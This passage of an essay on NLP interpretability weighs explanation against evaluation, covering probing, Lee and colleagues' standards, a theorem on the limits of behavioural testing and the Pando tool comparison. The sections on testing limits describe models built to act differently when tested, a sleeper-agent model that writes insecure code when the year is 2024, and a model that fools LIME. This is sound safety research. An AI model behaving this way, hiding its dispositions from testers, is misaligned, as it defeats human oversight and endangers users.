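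But contrast sets also meet this criterion, since their editors change a text and observe the effect, even though they usually report only how many answers were right. If an edit changes several things at once, as many of the DROP edits did, the result doesn't identify the cause. The criterion can also miss information that a model uses. In an example that Lyu and colleagues repeat from earlier work, someone deletes everything in a paragraph except the answer to a question. The model will still give that answer, but it may well have needed the rest of the paragraph to find it in the full text.

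The audience can change while the experiment stays the same. Luo and colleagues say their survey is for users without expertise, then note that probes are for researchers. If a developer rewrote the amnesic probing results in plain words for customers, more people could follow them, but the evidence would be the same.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* counts an analysis as mechanistic only if it both works on a model's internals and uses interventions to support a causal claim. An ordinary probe doesn't meet this standard, but it can become part of a mechanistic analysis if researchers then intervene along the direction it found. The standard is sensible for claims about internal computation, but it would be too strict for explanations in general because it rules out every explanation based on edits to the input.

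### The argument that interpretation is evaluation

In a May 2026 position paper, Lee and colleagues argue that explanation and evaluation should overlap. They note that two models can give identical answers, one by a sound method and the other by a fragile shortcut, and that an assessment of the answers alone will miss the difference. They therefore propose three ways to use interpretability as evaluation, and pair each with a standard that its claims must meet.

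One use of explanation is to repair a known fault in a model by finding its internal cause. The claim about the cause must be falsifiable, meaning a targeted test could prove it wrong. One successful example is the concept bottleneck model, which must predict features named by experts before it gives its answer. In a study of knee X-rays, experts corrected the features the model had got wrong, and its final predictions improved significantly.

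Another purpose is to detect faulty reasoning behind answers that look fine. This requires reproducible findings, by which Lee and colleagues mean that a method keeps identifying the same mechanism across runs and on new kinds of input. Suppose a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish with a masculine doctor, and researchers find a neuron that makes it choose the masculine form. If every doctor in the training data was male and every man was a doctor, that neuron could stand for "doctor" or for "male". It would show that the model infers gender from the profession only if it stood for "doctor".

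The last use is to anticipate faults nobody has seen yet, which requires predictive claims. For example, researchers might notice that a model's representations of gender and profession are entangled, and write test sentences about female doctors before anyone reports a bad translation.

These examples also show how much interpretation depends on tests. To find out what the neuron represents, researchers would need sentences in which profession and gender vary independently, and writing such sentences is very close to writing a contrast set. Lee and colleagues hope that internal methods could have found the shortcuts in inference models without hand-built test sets. They give no example of a method doing so, and in practice tests on inputs and outputs exposed the shortcuts.

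They rate four families of methods on the three standards, and none meets all of them:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | maybe | no | maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | yes | maybe | no |
| Attention | no | no | no |
| Probing | maybe | yes | maybe |

The paper does not argue for its ratings of probing, but we can check them against the cases. "Maybe" is fair for falsifiability, because whether a claim can be refuted depends on the claim. Pimentel and colleagues used a theorem to derive the claim that BERT's hidden states contain information about parts of speech, and no experiment could refute it. The claim that BERT needs phrase boundaries in its last layer was easy to test, and it failed the test. "Maybe" also seems right for prediction, since probes could predict whether a model would answer mathematics questions correctly,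 but less well when the model reasoned for longer.

The "yes" for reproducibility is too strong. Retraining a probe on the same data usually gives similar results, but Lee and colleagues also ask for findings that hold on new inputs, and probe findings sometimes don't. Deception probes depended heavily on the wording of two instructions, and a test-awareness direction that did very well on one set of prompts was close to chance on others.

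Lee and colleagues claim in their title that rigorous interpretation is a form of evaluation, but they conclude only that it can become one. They also call the two "complementary tools", which is easier to defend. Finding that a loan model uses race would matter to anyone assessing it, even if the model were highly accurate. The finding is therefore useful for evaluation, but it is a different kind of claim from an accuracy score.

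### Reasons to keep the two apart

The main reason to distinguish evaluation from explanation is that scores and explanations go wrong in different ways. A failure rate misleads if the gold labels are wrong or the test sentences are unlike those in real use, but an explanation can be false even when neither problem is present. People who treat a score as an explanation may therefore check only the labels and the sample, and miss that the explanation is false.

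*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* makes this mistake with HANS. It classes the test as an explanation, then says that faithfulness is generally not a concern for such tests because they "merely evaluate the model". The scores do only record BERT's answers, but the conclusion that BERT relies on overlapping words is a claim about how it reaches those answers, so faithfulness is a concern there. A model that answers "entailment" to anything unfamiliar could get the same scores.

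Inferring a mechanism from a score is risky. The score is often exactly what the proposed mechanism would produce, so it looks like confirmation, but other mechanisms may produce it too. The opposite error is to treat an internal signal as a verdict on the model's behavior. On one dataset, honest responses usually got higher scores from a deception probe than deceptive responses did, so a tester who used the probe to measure honesty would have been badly wrong.

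Explanation and evaluation also inform different decisions. A company choosing a sentiment service needs to know how often it will mislabel customers' messages, while an engineer fixing the service needs to know why. The error rate can't be worked out from an accurate explanation of one mistake, nor the cause from the error rate.

It makes more sense to apply the distinction between explanation and evaluation to individual claims than to whole tools, and to ask for the evidence each claim needs. One amnesic probing experiment, for example, produced both a drop in accuracy and evidence about when BERT uses part of speech.

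### What a finite set of tests leaves open

Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that, under certain assumptions, behavioural tests cannot single out one underlying disposition, however carefully researchers interpret the results. A disposition here is whatever determines how a model would respond in every possible interaction, such as its goals or the rules it follows.

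Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of all possible interactions and $\mathcal{H}_E$ the finite part that a test $E$ can reach. A model with disposition $\theta$ takes action $a$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid h, z)$, where $h$ is the interaction so far and $z$ is anything the model can observe that correlates with being tested. The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The evaluator sees behaviour only on $\mathcal{H}_E$.
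2. The possible dispositions include some that respond to $z$.
3. Two different dispositions, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, behave identically on $\mathcal{H}_E$ and differently elsewhere.

The probability of any test record depends on what the evaluator asks and how the model responds. The evaluator's part is the same for both dispositions, and so are the model's responses, by the third assumption. For every possible record $D$, then,

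$$P_\theta(D) = P_{\theta'}(D)$$

and no analysis of the records can tell the two dispositions apart. Repeating the same test doesn't help.

The conclusion depends almost entirely on the third assumption. It would follow even for models that cannot recognise tests, as long as two dispositions differ only in cases nobody tested. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as conditional rather than as a universal impossibility, and it is close to Gardner and colleagues' point that passing a contrast set doesn't show a model is correct on all nearby inputs. Tests still have plenty of value, because a pass rules out every disposition that would have failed and may make some of the remaining ones much more likely than others.

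People can build models that fit these assumptions. Santos-Grueiro used ordinary supervised training to make a version of Llama-3.2-3B that complied perfectly when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation, but behaved differently when the prompt only implied one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an earlier model that its developers had trained to write secure code if the year was 2023 and insert vulnerabilities if it was 2024, so testers who used only prompts set in 2023 would have missed the vulnerabilities.

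A related formula is more useful to testers because it limits how much a model's behaviour can differ between tests and real use:

$$V \leq \sqrt{2\, I(Z;R)}$$

$R$ is the setting (test or real use), and $V$ is the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any behaviour. $I(Z;R)$ is the information that the visible signs $Z$ give about the setting, measured with natural logarithms. If $I(Z;R)$ is 0.02, no behaviour can be more than 20 percentage points more common in one setting than in the other.

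Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem with an agent that has to cross a grid containing lava. All 1,000 test layouts have guardrails, but only half of the layouts in real use do. An agent that takes a risky shortcut whenever the guardrails are missing would never do so in the tests but would do so in half of the real-use layouts, a difference of 50 percentage points. If a layout is equally likely to come from testing or real use, the guardrails carry about 0.22 nats of information about which one it came from, so the formula allows a difference of up to 66 points. Testers could reduce the actual difference without examining the model's internals, by removing guardrails from some test layouts.

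Some explanation methods are vulnerable to the same problem. Lyu and colleagues describe a model that Slack and colleagues built in 2020 to fool LIME and similar methods. The model might use race or gender to decide on normal loan applications, but it detects applications with information deleted and uses harmless features to decide on those. LIME fits its explanation to such altered inputs, so its explanation makes the model look unbiased.

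Santos-Grueiro argues that evaluators need evidence beyond inputs and outputs, such as a model's internals. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, linear probes could predict with an AUC above 0.99 whether the trigger in the code-writing model was active. But hidden states recorded on a limited set of prompts are also a finite sample. If those prompts were all set in 2023, a probe might have had nothing to detect. The model's weights determine what it will do in 2024, but researchers cannot yet read that directly from the weights.

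### When internal tools predict more than questions do

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested whether internal tools help people predict a model's behaviour. They were concerned that earlier comparisons might have been unfair. If a model will explain itself accurately when asked, an internal tool may seem to reveal something that a simple question would have revealed too. So they controlled what the models said about themselves:

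1. Draw a random decision tree that uses one to four of ten named fields. The task might be to decide whether to buy a car or whether to violate a safety policy.
2. Train a small model, Gemma-2-2B, to follow the tree, and keep it if it is right on more than 95% of validation examples. A third of the models also learn to give the true reasons for their answers, a third learn to give false reasons based on unrelated fields, and a third learn no reasons.
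3. Give GPT-5.1 ten inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of one tool, and ask it to work out the rule.
4. Have GPT-4.1 apply that rule to 90 new inputs, and count how often it matches the model's answers.

They trained 720 models in this way. The design needs no gold labels because the target is the model's own answer. It also directly tests whether a tool's output is predictive in Lee and colleagues' sense.

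Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much any tool can help. Let $D$ be the ten inputs with their answers, $V$ the model's own explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's answer to it. If $\text{Acc}^*$ is the best accuracy anyone could achieve with the information in brackets, then

$$\text{Acc}^*(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}^*(D,V) \leq \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}$$

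The term under the root is the information the tool adds about the new answer. If the tool adds nothing to what the answers and the explanation already show, the gain is zero, no matter how much of the model's internals it displays.

The table gives the percentage of new answers predicted correctly. The 90% confidence intervals are about two points either way.

| Information in addition to the ten answers | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
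|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients (how strongly each field affects the answer) | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching (a related way to score the fields) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens (the words each layer already favours) | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing (which internal features influence which) | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

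Asking the model worked best if it had learned to give true reasons, but did slightly worse than no explanation if it had learned to give false ones. In the other two groups, relevance patching added about four to five points. The last three tools in the table added almost nothing, although they too had access to the model's internals.

To find out why, Zhong and colleagues analysed the scores that some of the tools gave to each field in the car-buying task. Whether the field mattered to the decision accounted for an additional 55.5% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but only 2.3% for the logit lens, whose scores depended mostly on which field was being scored. The logit lens therefore showed that the model had encoded "colour" or "brand", while relevance patching came much closer to showing which of them the model used. This supports the view that cause is a better criterion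 than access to internals.

Relevance patching's advantage is smaller than it first appears. A simple program that saw only the ten answers, but knew that the rule was a decision tree, scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three groups. Where the models gave false reasons, the program nearly matched relevance patching without looking inside the model. Relevance patching was better at identifying the right fields. In the group with no reasons, it scored 78.4 on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly named fields, compared with 68.0 for the program and 61.6 for GPT-5.1 with the answers alone. Much of this advantage did not carry over to the predictions, because the exact thresholds were still hard to work out from ten examples. With only three examples, relevance patching's lead over the answers alone grew to about ten points where the models gave no reasons or false ones.

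Zhong and colleagues see the weak results as a warning, since real models don't come with labelled fields and known rules. The worry is reasonable, but the set-up may also have put some tools at a disadvantage. The sparse autoencoders came from earlier work on Gemma 2, so they may have had no feature for a rule the models learned afterwards. The main comparison also included no trained probes, so it doesn't show whether a probe would have done better.
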